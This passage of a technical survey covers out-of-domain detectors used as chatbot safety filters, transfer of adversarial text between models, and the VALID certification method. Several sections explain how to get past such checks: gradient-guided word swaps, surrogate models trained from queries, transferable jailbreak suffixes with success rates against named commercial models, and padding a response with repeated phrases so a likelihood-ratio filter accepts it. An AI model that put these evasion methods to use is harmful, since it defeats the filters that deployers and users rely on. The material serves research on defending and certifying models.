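| Law | BoolQ | 0.387 | 0.888 | 0.269 | 0.131 |
| Law | PIQA | 0.924 | 0.992 | 0.854 | 0.005 |

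Zhang and colleagues conclude that scoring the answer alone consistently works best. That is true for law, but for mathematics, scoring the answer conditioned on the question did better on all three sets. The answer-only score is still the only one that stays above 0.5 in every row. A deployer who chose a score based on the mathematics results would have picked one that does worse than chance for law.

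The law results probably have to do with which model generated the answers. The specialist model generated each answer from the question, so it tends to give that answer a high probability whatever the subject. Leaving the question out of the calculation removes this advantage.

The method also works better because the specialist models answer off-domain questions badly. When asked whether the United States has nuclear power plants, the mathematics model calculated the percentage of states that had them and ended with a number. On another factual question, it kept repeating one sentence. A capable general model would answer both questions in normal prose, so these figures don't directly apply to a chatbot that uses such a model to generate its answers.

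### Changes of setting and changes of meaning

*Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts and How to Detect Them* (Arora, Huang and He, 2021) distinguishes two ways a text can differ from the training data. In a background shift, the setting or style changes but the feature that matters for the task stays the same. Film and book reviews, for example, use different nouns but similar words of praise. In a semantic shift, the feature that matters takes on a new value, as when a flight-booking assistant receives a request for a meal voucher.

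One study compared two ways to detect out-of-domain text. The first fine-tunes GPT-2 on in-domain text and uses the average log likelihood per token as its score. The second trains a classifier for a task, such as telling good reviews from bad ones, and uses the classifier's confidence. Likelihood worked better in 11 of the 12 dataset pairs with a background shift. When film-review sentences were in-domain and reviews of local businesses were out-of-domain, likelihood had an AUC of 0.987, compared with 0.575 for confidence.

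For semantic shifts, the classifier's confidence instead outperformed the likelihood. With the five largest categories of a news site as the familiar set and the other 36 as the unfamiliar one, the likelihood scored 0.602 and the classifier's confidence 0.789. On a similar split of encyclopedia entries, the likelihood scored 0.754 and the confidence 0.888.

These experiments used a plain likelihood, and a ratio may do better on semantic shifts because it cancels some of the background. The pattern is still a concern for deployers whose forbidden responses sound like the permitted ones. Tax advice from a health chatbot would differ from its permitted answers in nearly every noun, but a treatment recommendation from the clinical research assistant, which is only allowed to explain configuration, could share most of its vocabulary with permitted answers.

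### Why repetition scores high

Arora and colleagues also tested the likelihood detector on deliberately difficult examples. The familiar data were sentence pairs, and the task was to decide whether the second sentence followed from the first. In one difficult set, every first sentence ended with "and true is true" repeated five times. A person would notice the change at once, and a simple word-counting classifier that had seen such examples separated them perfectly. The likelihood detector had an AUC of 0.196, so it usually rated the padded texts as more familiar than normal ones. On pairs in which the second sentence nearly repeated the first but swapped in an antonym, its AUC was 0.045.

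Language models assign high probability to repeated text, as Holtzman and colleagues described in 2020. A model predicts each token from those before it, so once a phrase has appeared, another copy becomes a likely continuation. Suppose a four-token phrase has a probability of 2⁻²⁰ the first time, 2⁻⁴ the second time and 2⁻¹ each time after that. One copy then has a negative log-probability of 20 bits, or 5 bits per token. Five copies have 20 + 4 + 1 + 1 + 1 = 27 bits over 20 tokens, or 1.35 bits per token. The whole text is less likely than a single copy, but its average token is much more likely, and the detector used that average. Arora and colleagues note that an attacker could exploit this.

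A ratio per token may have the same weakness. In the earlier example, the response "hide your income" had a log ratio of 12 over three tokens, or 4 per token, and the rule with k = 2 rejected it. Suppose the response repeats the phrase, which leaves the tax advice unchanged, and both models predict the second copy equally well. The log ratio stays at 12 but now covers six tokens, or 2 per token, so the rule accepts the response. Real models' predictions for the repeated words will not match this exactly, so a real attack might need more copies or might fail.

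### Detectors that compare meanings

Some detectors compare embeddings (lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning) instead of using likelihoods. Liu, Zhan and colleagues (2023) found in *How Good Are LLMs at Out-of-Distribution Detection?* that a simple measure of the angle between embeddings outperformed the other detectors they tested on large language models.

The most ambitious recent version is T3, which Ganguly, Sankar and colleagues (2026), in *Trust The Typical*, propose as a general safety filter. They object that likelihood ratios require two large models to run and that the base model may not cover every anomaly. T3 learns only from acceptable prompts, about 40,000 of them from public collections of instructions, and flags whatever differs from these. It works in four steps:

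1. Three embedding models each convert the prompt into a point.
2. T3 draws a ball around every safe prompt, just large enough to reach its k-th nearest safe neighbour. It records whether the new prompt lies in any of these balls and how many of them contain it.
3. It draws a similar ball around the new prompt, reaching its k-th nearest neighbour among the prompts under test. It records whether this ball contains any safe prompts and what share of them it contains.
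4. The four measurements from each of the three embedding models make twelve numbers. A statistical model of the values that safe prompts produce turns them into an anomaly score.

Ganguly and colleagues tested T3 on 18 benchmarks of toxic, hateful and otherwise harmful text. At a threshold that catches 95% of the offensive posts in the OffensEval benchmark, T3 wrongly flagged 2.0% of safe prompts, compared with 75.2% for the best competing method. On a hate speech dataset, the figures were 3.5% and 61.7%. Accuracy varied by less than 2% across more than 14 languages, although the safe examples were all in English. Checking a response every 20 tokens during generation added less than 6% to the running time.

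The safe examples cover many subjects, so in this form T3 would presumably accept a polite question about tax. A health service would need to replace those examples with health questions, and T3 would then again have to separate related subjects, which is harder.

T3 also depends on the claim that adversarial prompts must deviate from natural language. This claim fits the meaningless suffix in the health chatbot example but fits poorly with the fluent, reworded questions of Lei and colleagues.

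Four of the benchmarks, including AdvBench and HarmBench, are collections of requests for testing language models against misuse. High accuracy on them is good evidence that T3 detects known kinds of requests. But because the collections are fixed before T3 scores them, this accuracy doesn't measure T3's resistance to a search that uses T3's anomaly score.

The mathematical results for T3 are also about averages. One theorem concerns the first measurement in step 2, which is 1 if the prompt lies in any safe ball and 0 otherwise. If a share α of harmful prompts falls outside the region that safe prompts occupy, its average over harmful prompts approaches 1 − α as the safe collection grows. With α = 0.99, that limit is 0.01. An attacker would look for the remaining 1% of harmful prompts, and the theorem does not bound how easy they are to find.

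### Average accuracy and the worst case

Tests on attacked text don't necessarily close this gap. *Toward Stronger Textual Attack Detectors* (Colombo, Picot et al., 2023) introduces a benchmark built from nine published attacks that alter words or characters until a classifier makes a mistake. The paper's detector, LAROUSSE, tries to recognise the altered texts from their embeddings. The attacks target only the classifier, so the benchmark doesn't cover an attacker who also tries to evade the detector. Colombo and colleagues point out that LAROUSSE's score has no gradient to follow, which blocks some white-box attacks, but a black-box search doesn't need a gradient.

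Suppose a detector uses a log ratio per token and accepts every text that scores 2 or less. In a test on 1,000 in-domain texts and 1,000 off-domain texts, it accepts 990 of the in-domain texts and rejects 990 of the off-domain texts, so it classifies 99% of the test texts correctly.

An attacker starts with an off-domain text that scores 4. At each step the search tries 20 rewordings that keep the meaning and retains the one with the lowest score. If the best rewording lowers the score by 0.1, the text reaches 2 after 20 steps and 400 trials, and the detector accepts it. (Where the detector judges responses, the attacker also needs a prompt that makes the chatbot write this text, which may take a second search.)

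The search would work just as well if the detector had rejected all 1,000 off-domain texts instead of accepting ten, or had rejected a million more from the same source, as long as small rewordings kept lowering the score. The attacker produces the final text by selecting 20 changes that each lower the score, and a random sample of off-domain texts would almost never contain it.

If the researchers learned of the attack and added the text to their test set, the detector would reject 990 of 1,001 off-domain texts. Its detection rate would fall from 99.0% to 98.9%, while the attacker could still get the same text accepted every time.

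## Adversarial text that carries over from one model to another

The attacker in the last example needed 400 trials to get one text past the detector, because each trial gave the score of only one rewording. An attacker who has a model's weights can estimate the effect of every word swap at once. Text found this way may also work on a model whose weights are secret, such as the guide model in a domain test.

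### How a gradient ranks word swaps

An attack on an image can follow the gradient directly, changing every pixel slightly in the direction that raises the score. Text can't be changed in such small steps, so *HotFlip* (Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues, 2017) uses the gradient to predict the effect of replacing a whole character or word.

A text classifier can receive each word as a list with one entry per word in the vocabulary. The entry for the word that is present is 1, and all others are 0. The classifier's arithmetic also works for other numbers, so the score has a derivative for every entry, including those that are 0. Replacing word a with word b lowers one entry from 1 to 0 and raises another from 0 to 1. If the score kept changing at its present rate, the effect would be

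estimated change = (derivative for b) − (derivative for a).

Take a toy sentiment classifier with the vocabulary "not", "good" and "bad", which reads texts of two words. "Good" counts +1, "bad" counts −1 and "not" counts 0, but a "not" in first place reverses the sign of the word after it. Writing x₁ and x₂ for the entries of the two words, the total is

s = x₁(good) − x₁(bad) + [1 − 2x₁(not)] × [x₂(good) − x₂(bad)],

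and the probability that the text is positive is 1 / (1 + e^(−s)). For "not good", s is −1 and the probability is 0.27. The derivatives of s at this text are:

| Position | not | good | bad |
|---|---|---|---|
| First word | −2 | +1 | −1 |
| Second word | 0 | −1 | +1 |

At s = −1, the probability rises at a rate of 0.197 per unit of s. The estimate for replacing "not" with "good" is therefore 0.197 × [1 − (−2)] = 0.59. The same calculation covers all four possible swaps:

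| New text | Estimated change in probability | True change |
|---|---|---|
| good good | +0.59 | +0.61 |
| not bad | +0.39 | +0.46 |
| bad good | +0.20 | +0.23 |
| not not | +0.20 | +0.23 |

The estimates are a little low because the probability curve gets steeper towards s = 0. They rank the swaps correctly, but they can't be added together. The estimates for the two best swaps sum to 0.98, which would raise the probability to an impossible 1.25. Making both swaps produces "good bad", which has a probability of 0.5, because "bad" raised the score only while "not" stood in front of it. A search therefore has to recalculate the gradient as it goes.

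With a realistic vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, a 20-token text has about a million possible single swaps. Testing them all means running the model about a million times, while the gradient estimate needs only one forward and one backward pass. Defenders can use the estimate too. *OutFlip* (2021) applies the formula to whole words to generate off-domain examples for detectors of unfamiliar requests.

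In the toy example, the score rises because the text becomes more positive, whereas an attack looks for swaps that raise the score without changing the meaning. Ebrahimi and colleagues tested such an attack on a classifier that reads news articles character by character and sorts them into four subjects. The attack fooled the classifier on more than 90% of articles, even counting only errors made with a confidence of at least 0.9. People hardly noticed the changes, and their median accuracy at the same task fell from 87.5% to 85.7%.

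Training the classifier on such altered texts lowered the attack's success rate from 98.2% to 69.3%, while training it on random character changes lowered the rate only to 95.6%. Similarly, training Hein and colleagues' image classifiers on random noise had not prepared them for optimised noise.

Swapping whole words was far harder. When the researchers required the new word to have a similar meaning and the same part of speech, they could fool a film-review classifier on only 41 sentences, or 2% of those it had classified correctly. The figure is low mostly because the swaps had to preserve the meaning, which someone writing a prompt for a chatbot doesn't have to do.

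### One addition for many inputs

Wallace, Feng and colleagues (2019), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP*, dropped that requirement. They searched for a trigger, a short sequence of tokens that causes the same error when placed in front of almost any text. Their models represent each token as an embedding, so the estimated change from swapping token a for token b becomes

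(e_b − e_a) · g,

where e_a and e_b are the two embeddings, g is the gradient averaged over a batch of texts, and the dot means multiplying matching entries and adding the results. Averaging favours tokens that work on the whole batch over those that work on one text. Three added words lowered a sentiment classifier's accuracy on positive film reviews from 86.2% to 29.1%.

The researchers also tested triggers on models not used in the search. In one task, a model must decide whether a second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it, or does neither. They searched for single-word triggers using two models and tested them on a third. The table gives accuracies averaged over the five best words for each correct answer.

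| Correct answer | Hidden model, no trigger | Hidden model, trigger | Two models used in the search, trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follows | 90.9% | 0.6% | 0.8% and 0.5% |
| Neither | 83.0% | 19.0% | 3.8% and 16.0% |
| Contradicts | 85.2% | 65.8% | 78.3% and 66.6% |

For two of the three answers, the hidden model lost more accuracy than either model the researchers had attacked directly. Attacks also transferred between sizes of the same language model. A trigger found on the smallest GPT-2 made it write explicitly racist statements in 63% of samples, and made a version three times as large do so in 58%.

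### Attacking a hidden model through a surrogate

An attacker who cannot see the target's weights can run the search on a surrogate, a model that stands in for the target. The procedure has four steps:

1. Send inputs to the target and record its outputs.
2. Train the surrogate to reproduce those outputs.
3. Optimise an input on the surrogate, where gradients are available.
4. Try the result on the target.

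In *Transferability in Machine Learning*, Papernot and colleagues (2016) needed only 800 queries to build surrogates for commercial classification systems from Amazon and Google. Amazon's system misclassified 96.19% of the inputs they optimised on these surrogates, and Google's misclassified 88.94%. If the target accepts no queries, the attacker can train the surrogate on similar data instead.

The surrogate doesn't have to share the target's design. According to the survey *Adversarial Attacks and Defences* (2018), the choice of design has a limited effect on transfer, and attacks transfer even to decision trees, which have no gradient. Transfer does improve as the surrogate learns more precisely where the target switches from one label to another, according to *Defense Against the Dark Arts* (2018), an overview of the field.

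A search on one surrogate can exploit quirks that the target lacks. Wallace and colleagues saw this with models that answer questions about a passage. Their trigger for "why" questions produced the chosen wrong answer in 49.7% of cases on one hidden model. Removing some of its tokens made it less effective on the surrogate but raised its success on the hidden model to 72.9%. (The 72% in the paper's abstract seems to be this figure, so it describes a transferred trigger that the researchers had adjusted by querying the hidden model.)

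Optimising on several surrogates at once is another way to avoid relying on one model's quirks. *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* (2018) argues that an input that fools every model in a group is more likely to fool one outside it. Wallace and colleagues used two surrogates for the "who", "when" and "where" questions. The success rate on the hidden models rose in seven of nine comparisons, in one case from 5.9% to 30.7%, and fell in the other two.

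### Why two models share a weakness

A change to a text transfers from one model to another if it relies on something both models have learned. Suppose a second toy classifier hasn't learned that "not" reverses the next word, and instead adds −2 for "not", +1 for "good" and −1 for "bad". Both classifiers give "not good" a total of −1. Replacing "not" with "good" raises both totals to 2, so this change transfers. Replacing "good" with "bad" instead raises the original classifier's total to +1 but lowers the second one's to −3, so it doesn't transfer.

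For linear classifiers, which multiply each input value by a weight and add up the results, one can calculate how much transfers. Let the target have weights w and the surrogate weights v. Moving an input a distance d directly against v lowers the target's score by

d × |w| × cos θ,

where |w| is the length of w and θ is the angle between the two sets of weights. If cos θ is 0.8, the attacker has to move the input 25% further than with the target's own weights. If it is 0, the attack has no effect. Two unrelated sets of weights for a picture with thousands of pixels would be almost at right angles, so successful transfer is a sign that the models have learned related weights. *Defense Against the Dark Arts* illustrates this with two linear classifiers that learned similar weights from different subsets of handwritten 3s and 7s.

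*Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models* (Ball, Hasrati and colleagues, 2025) traces two broader explanations for transfer to research on images. In 2017, Tramèr and colleagues found that the decision boundaries of two models, the surfaces where each model switches labels, often lie closer to each other than to a typical input, so a step long enough to cross one usually crosses the other. They also derived conditions on the data under which attacks transfer between simple models, and showed that transfer is not inevitable by constructing a task where attacks on one type of model failed on another.

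Ilyas and colleagues proposed in 2019 that models share features that predict the label well but people don't notice. To test this, they altered training pictures so that a classifier mistook them for another class, then relabelled them as that class. To a person, the result might look like a picture of a dog wrongly labelled "cat". A new classifier trained only on these pictures still did far better than chance on ordinary, correctly labelled ones, so the invisible alterations must have contained real information about cats. Different models trained on cat pictures can all learn this information, and an attack that uses it can then fool them all.

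The two accounts are compatible, since models that rely on the same features tend to place their boundaries in similar positions. Demontis and colleagues argued in 2019 that the complexity of the models and the similarity of their gradients also affect transfer.

The sentence-pair task provides direct evidence of a shared feature in text. Wallace and colleagues measured how strongly each word in the training data was associated with each answer, and their trigger words ranked near the top. When they added words strongly associated with "contradicts" without running the search, accuracy on pairs where the second sentence followed from the first fell below 4%. All three models had learned the same shortcut from the same flawed dataset. The question-answering triggers had no such simple origin, and adding strongly associated words there worked little better than adding the target answer alone.

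### The dispute over universal suffixes

Attackers of language models often don't need to train a surrogate, because many capable models are public. Zou and colleagues (2023), in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, searched for a suffix that makes several public models likely to begin complying with many harmful requests. They ran the search on the open chat models Vicuna and, in one run, also Guanaco, then tried the suffixes on five proprietary models. The table gives the share of 388 harmful requests that each target attempted to answer.

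| Target | No suffix | Suffix from Vicuna | Suffix from Vicuna and Guanaco | Any of four suffixes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 1.8% | 34.3% | 47.4% | 86.6% |
| GPT-4 | 8.0% | 34.5% | 29.1% | 46.9% |
| Claude 1 | 0.0% | 2.6% | 37.6% | 47.9% |
| Claude 2 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 1.8% | 2.1% |
| PaLM 2 | 0.0% | 31.7% | 36.1% | 66.0% |

In the last column, an attack counts as successful if at least one of four suffixes worked. The paper's overview gives slightly higher figures for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, 87.9% and 53.6%. For PaLM 2, any success among eight responses per prompt counted, which inflates its rates relative to the other models. Adding Guanaco to the search helped greatly against Claude 1 but not against GPT-4. Success on the hidden models rose during the first half of the search and then fell as the suffix became too specific to the surrogates.

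These results led many people to think that such suffixes work on nearly any model. Meade, Patel and Reddy (2024), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal*, repeated the search three times for each of the same combinations of source models and tested the suffixes on 13 open models. They measured how much a suffix raised the share of harmful responses, using a separate model to judge the responses. Zou and colleagues' original code checked for refusal phrases, a cruder test that can count a useless response as a success.

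Some suffixes transferred to MPT and Guanaco. For Gemma-7B, Llama-2-7B and Starling-7B-β, the average increase was zero. The researchers had set any negative change to zero before averaging, so none of the suffixes can have raised the rate on these three models. Suffixes failed to transfer even between the 7-billion-parameter and 13-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2, in either direction.

The adversarial text transferred worst to the Llama 2, Gemma and Starling models, the only ones of the 13 that had gone through safety training based on preferences between responses, such as DPO. It sometimes failed on other models too, including OpenChat-3.5. Models that had only been fine-tuned on examples of good behaviour were generally much easier to attack, and the search succeeded against them faster and more often. Some of them still appeared as safe as the preference-trained models on plain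 requests. One, fine-tuned on responses from Llama 2, gave harmful responses to just 0.2% of those requests.

A "universal" suffix can be one that works for many requests or one that works on many models. Meade and colleagues confirm much of the first claim, finding that most suffixes also worked for new kinds of harmful request on the models that were easy to attack. They dispute the claim that suffixes work on many models. They say a suffix transfers consistently only if it works on most other models, and a search is reliable only if most of its runs find a good suffix, and they found that Zou and colleagues' search met neither standard.

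The two papers also measure success differently. Zou and colleagues report the success rate of the best suffix or the combined success of several, while Meade and colleagues average over independent runs. An attacker can try several suffixes and keep whichever works, so the best result is more relevant to a deployer. The averages show that the search often fails, but they don't rule out a suffix that would succeed. Meade and colleagues say they don't claim that such suffixes cannot exist. They also reproduced the transfer to GPT-3.5 but found little transfer to GPT-4.

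Findings on direct attacks conflict more seriously. Zou and colleagues reported 84% success on new requests when they optimised a suffix on Llama-2-7B itself. Meade and colleagues found that direct attacks on preference-trained models often failed, with an average increase in success of only 4 percentage points on Llama-2-13B. Differences in the judges and the selection of requests may explain some of this gap.

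More recent attacks transfer better. *Obscure but Effective* (2026) optimised readable prompts instead of strings of meaningless tokens, and tested every pairing of Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4o, DeepSeek-Reasoner, Qwen3 and Grok 3. Depending on the pairing, 76% to 96% of attacks optimised on one model succeeded on another, and the average over the 20 pairings was about 86%. All the rates are multiples of 2%, which suggests only about 50 requests per pairing, so small differences between pairings mean little. The models date from 2024 and 2025, and their developers have since released stronger ones.

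The rates may be high because the prompts are readable. Any capable model can interpret an ordinary sentence, while a string of meaningless tokens exploits how a particular model processes it. Readability would also make the attacks harder to catch with filters such as T3, which rely on adversarial prompts looking unusual.

### What predicts transfer

Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025), in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, looked for properties that predict when an attack will transfer. They applied 33 known ways of disguising a harmful request to each of 313 requests and gave the resulting 10,329 inputs to 20 open models. Each model responded ten times to every input, and a judge scored each response from 0 to 1 for how fully it answered the harmful request. An attack's strength on the source model is the average of its ten scores on that model. The attack succeeds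 on the target model if its highest score there is at least 0.5.

The researchers used 10,000 ordinary prompts to measure how similarly two models represent text. For each prompt, they listed its 100 nearest neighbours in each model, meaning the other prompts that the model represents most similarly. The similarity score is the number of prompt-neighbour pairs that appear in both models' lists divided by the number that appear in at least one. For example, if each model listed three neighbours for a single prompt and two were the same, the score would be 2/4, or 0.5. The measure uses no harmful requests, so it cannot simply reflect similar safety training.

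They then used AUC to measure how well an attack's strength on the source model predicts its success on the target. The AUC here is the probability that an attack that worked on the target was stronger on the source than one that didn't. It was never low between very similar models, but it was also high for some dissimilar pairs, so great similarity appears to be enough for transfer but isn't necessary.

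The relationship looked stronger among models with at least 14 billion parameters, which Angell and colleagues take as a sign that it strengthens with scale. But only six of the models are that large, giving 15 pairs, and three of the six are successive versions of the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3. Closely related models are likely to have similar representations and weaknesses, whatever their size.

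An experiment gives better evidence that similarity causes transfer. The researchers trained surrogates to imitate a target's responses to harmless requests. This made the surrogates' representations more similar to the target's, and attacks on the surrogates became more successful against the target. The effect may also help explain the high transfer rates that Zou and colleagues found for GPT-3.5, since Vicuna was trained on conversations with ChatGPT. It also means that a deployer who hides a model's weights but lets anyone query it still gives attackers useful information.

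*Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (2025) seems at first to contradict this emphasis on shared representations. Its attacks on image pixels transferred well between image classifiers, but attacks that altered the values inside one network failed on others, even those with an identical design. For language models, it tested soft prompts, which are lists of numbers fed to the model in place of the embeddings of real tokens. These worked almost only on the model they were optimised for.

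The findings are compatible, because Angell and colleagues' measure compares which prompts are neighbours, not the numbers that represent them. Two models can group prompts the same way but represent them with different coordinates, much as two maps of one city can have different grids. A soft prompt is made of one model's coordinates and is meaningful only in that model, whereas each model converts text into its own coordinates.

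Ball and colleagues examined meaningless suffixes in more detail, with 10,000 of them for each of four open models. They worked with a refusal direction, which is the average internal activation for harmful requests minus the average for harmless ones. Three quantities went with successful transfer:

- how closely the activation for the request, without a suffix, lines up with the refusal direction (the less it does, the easier the attack);
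- how far the suffix pushes the activation against that direction;
- how far the suffix moves the activation sideways, at right angles to it, which mattered less and varied between models.

When a suffix made for one request was tested on another, the similarity in meaning between the two requests explained surprisingly little of the variation in success, at most 4.8%. Some suffixes failed on the request they were made for but worked on others.

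Adversarial suffixes from Llama 3.2, which was harder to attack, transferred better to Qwen 2.5 than Qwen 2.5's did to Llama 3.2. This suggests that a surrogate that is harder to attack may produce stronger attacks, but Meade and colleagues found no consistent transfer from the preference-trained models they used as sources.

Ball and colleagues' three quantities concern whether a model refuses, which a domain test on the response does not use. An attack on a likelihood ratio has to change the probabilities of whole responses, so how well it transfers should depend on how closely the surrogate's probabilities match the hidden model's. Models trained on similar text may have quite similar probabilities, perhaps more similar than their refusals, but the refusal experiments did not measure this.

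## VALID, a certificate that ignores the prompt

However an attacker finds a prompt, it affects a likelihood ratio only through the models that read it. VALID, the method of Emde and colleagues, therefore keeps the prompt away from the guide model G. The name stands for Verified Adversarial LLM Output via Iterative Dismissal. The system handles a prompt x in four steps:

1. The general model L reads x and proposes a response y.
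2. The system counts the N tokens in y and computes two probabilities, L(y | x) and G(y). The guide reads only the response.
3. If log [L(y | x) / G(y)] is at most k × N, the user receives y.
4. Otherwise the system discards y and L proposes another response. After T rejected proposals, the system declines the request.

The test in step 3 is the one from the health chatbot example. L together with this procedure forms the certified system M.

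### The bound and its proof

Emde and colleagues prove that, for every prompt x,

M(y | x) ≤ 2^(kN) × T × G(y).

The prompt appears only on the left-hand side. The deployer picks k and T, and the response y determines N and G(y), so the deployer can calculate the right-hand side before an attacker submits any prompt. The right-hand side is therefore an atomic certificate for y.

The proof is short. Take T = 1, any response y and any prompt x. There are two cases:

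- L(y | x) is greater than 2^(kN) × G(y). The log ratio is then above k × N, so the system rejects y and the probability that the user receives it is 0.
- L(y | x) is at most 2^(kN) × G(y). The system accepts y, so the user receives it exactly as often as L proposes it, which is at most 2^(kN) × G(y).

When M has T tries, it returns y on a given try only if the system rejects all earlier proposals, L then proposes y, and the system accepts it. The last two steps together have a probability of at most 2^(kN) × G(y), and requiring the earlier rejections can't raise that bound. Adding the bound over all T tries gives the factor T.

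In the health chatbot example, with k = 2 and T = 1, the guide gave "hide your income" a probability of 1/65,536. No prompt can therefore make the system return that exact text more than 2⁶/65,536 = 1/1,024 of the time. For "drink more water", which had a guide probability of 1/64, the limit is 2⁶/64 = 1, which appropriately leaves a good answer unrestricted. The hostile prompt made L write the tax advice with probability 1/16, and the system rejected it, so an attacker who wants this exact text has to find a prompt that makes L less likely to write it.

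The factor T is often larger than necessary. If L's proposals for x fail the test with probability φ, an accepted response y has probability exactly L(y | x) × (1 − φ^T) / (1 − φ). For T = 5, the multiplier is 1.1 when φ is 0.1 and 4.9 when φ is 0.99. The certificate must use the full factor of 5 because φ depends on the prompt, which the attacker chooses.

The proof doesn't depend on what the attacker knows or how good the guide is, so the limit holds even against an attacker who has the weights of both models. It would also hold with an untrained guide, though it would then be useless. The proof does require L to propose y with the same probability that the test uses. If a deployer lowers L's temperature, which makes likely tokens even likelier, but computes the ratio at the original temperature, L could propose some responses more often than the bound allows.

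### Why the guide must not read the prompt

The accept-or-reject procedure comes from *On Provable Copyright Protection for Generative Models* (Vyas, Kakade and Barak, 2023), which sought a way to stop a model from reproducing protected works in its training data. The paper calls a model near access-free if, for each protected work, its output probabilities stay within a set factor of those of a safe model trained without that work. The paper's CP-k algorithm uses two further models trained on separate parts of the data. If a work occurs only once in the data, at least one of these models was trained without it. The algorithm rejects any output to which the main model gives a much higher probability than at least one of the two does.

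The safe models in that method take the user's prompt as input, so the guarantee applies to one prompt at a time. This makes some sense for copyright. If a user pastes in a page of a novel and asks for a copy, even a model that was not trained on the novel will produce one, so the training data did not cause the copying. But *Blameless Users in a Clean Room* (2025) proves that a near access-free model can still enable verbatim copying, and notes that the guarantee does not cover a user who sends many prompts.

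A domain certificate has to hold for whatever the user types. If VALID's guide also read the prompt, the same proof would give

M(y | x) ≤ 2^(kN) × T × G(y | x).

The right-hand side now depends on x. To get a limit for every prompt, the deployer would need the largest value of G(y | x) over all prompts, including those that contain y and ask the model to repeat it. Language models are good at copying, so this value would be high. If the guide copies each of ten tokens with probability 0.99, then G(y | x) is about 0.90, and multiplying by 2^(kN) raises the limit far above 1. The certificate would then be uninformative, because every probability is at most 1.

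A small specialist guide might be bad at copying, but testing it on many prompts wouldn't give a certificate. The tests would give only a lower bound on the highest value G(y | x) can reach, and a certificate needs a proven upper bound over all prompts. General models have the same problem. Emde and colleagues know of no certificate for L alone except the trivial upper bound of 1 on every probability.

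### What the guide misses without the question

Some responses are in-domain for one question and off-domain for another. Emde and colleagues give the example of a tax chatbot. "Once a year" is a good answer to a question about how often a tax report is due. But the guide scores the response without the prompt, so the system may also accept "Once a year" when a user asks how often to shower, where it is off-domain and bad advice. They suggest fine-tuning L to restate the subject in its answers, so that the text the guide scores includes the word "shower".

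Hiding the question from the guide also raises the log ratio of good answers. If a patient asks about a rare drug and the answer names it, L might give the name probability 1/2 because it appears in the question, while the guide, without the question, gives it 1/32,768. That single token adds 14 to the log ratio, which is the total allowance for seven tokens at k = 2. If many good answers are like this, the deployer has to raise k, which weakens every certificate. Restating the subject in each answer would probably add to this problem, because L can easily predict the repeated words from the question and the guide can't.

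The guide measures only how closely a text resembles its training data. Emde and colleagues expect that it often can't distinguish a sentence from a similar one with the opposite meaning, so dangerous medical advice may get much the same limit as sound advice. They describe VALID as a way of "shushing" a model rather than aligning it.

### How length changes the limit

The table applies the bound to the researchers' earlier example, in which L gives every token a probability of 0.1, while G gives in-domain tokens 0.05 and off-domain tokens 0.01. Each response has ten tokens, with k = 2 and T = 1.

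| | In-domain | Off-domain |
|---|---|---|
| Likelihood under L | 10⁻¹⁰ | 10⁻¹⁰ |
| Likelihood under G | about 10⁻¹³ | 10⁻²⁰ |
| Log ratio | 10 | 33.2 |
| Allowance (k × N) | 20 | 20 |
| Decision | accept | reject |
| Atomic certificate | about 10⁻⁷ | about 10⁻¹⁴ |

The in-domain certificate is about 1,000 times higher than L's likelihood, so it doesn't restrict the in-domain response. The off-domain certificate is about 10,000 times lower than L's likelihood, so the system would let the off-domain response through only if L became that much less likely to write it.

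Although the threshold is set per token, the certificate depends on the response's length. Each off-domain token in the example multiplies the limit by 2² × 0.01 = 0.04, so the limit is 0.04 for a one-token response, about 10⁻¹⁴ for ten tokens and about 10⁻²⁸ for twenty. Short forbidden responses therefore have the weakest certificates. A single short response can determine the domain certificate, because the domain certificate is the largest value in the set.

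The limit shrinks with length only if the guide's average probability per token (the geometric mean) is below 2^(−k), which is 1/4 here. Repetition can push the average above that. Suppose the response repeats "hide your income", and the guide gives each further copy a probability of 1/4. Each copy adds three tokens, which multiplies the limit by 2⁶ × 1/4 = 16:

| Copies of the phrase | Limit |
|---|---|
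| 1 | 1/1,024 |
| 2 | 1/64 |
| 3 | 1/4 |
| 4 | 4 (no limit) |

The advice is the same in every row. Emde and colleagues found a harmless version of this in a collection of newsgroup posts, where passages repeating "Nanaimo British Columbia" had the highest likelihood under both models. For that collection, they reported the 99.99th percentile of likelihood instead of the maximum.

The VALID paper suggests leaving texts like these out of the forbidden set F. It proposes asking whether an attacker would want the text and whether it could harm anyone. "The sky is blue" written three times is neither useful to an attacker nor harmful, so it can be left out. A love poem harms nobody, but a deployer may still want to forbid it because many users might ask for one and strain the system. Tax advice repeated four times is still tax advice, so it belongs in F, even though its certificate may be worthless.

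### Tests on three subjects

The researchers tested VALID on three target domains, each with its own guide trained from scratch:

| Target domain | General model L | Parameters in guide G | Off-domain texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shakespeare's plays | Gemma-2 (2 billion), fine-tuned | 34 million | Film reviews, sentence pairs from a reasoning test, an old Bible translation |
| Newsgroup posts on computer science | Gemma-2 (2 billion), fine-tuned | 109 million | Posts on other subjects, plus the texts above |
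| Medical research questions (PubMedQA) | Llama-3 (8 billion) | 184 million | Answers to non-medical encyclopedia questions (SQuAD) |

In the first two domains, the models received 128 tokens of a text as the prompt and scored the next 128 as the response. The medical guide learned from about 200,000 questions and answers, then from L's answers to half of those questions. All of this took about two hours on eight high-end processors.

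A deployer could avoid the procedure by letting a small specialist model answer users directly, but such models tend to perform poorly. On an artificial number-sorting task, a small model trained only on that task produced valid results 60% to 67% of the time, compared with 91% to 93% for a larger model trained on several tasks.

With k set so that the system wrongly rejects 10% of in-domain texts, at least 95% of off-domain texts in every domain had an atomic certificate below 10⁻¹⁰. This result is weaker than it sounds because any particular long text is improbable. For example, a 128-token text in which every token has probability 1/2 has a likelihood of about 3 × 10⁻³⁹.

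A 2024 workshop version of Emde and colleagues' paper also gives the in-domain figures. The table shows the share of texts whose certificate is at or below each level, again at a 10% false rejection rate.

| Certificate at most | Shakespeare, in / off | Computer science, in / off | Medical, in / off |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁵ | 100% / 100% | 100% / 100% | 73.6% / 99.7% |
| 10⁻¹⁰ | 100% / 100% | 100% / 100% | 59.9% / 95.1% |
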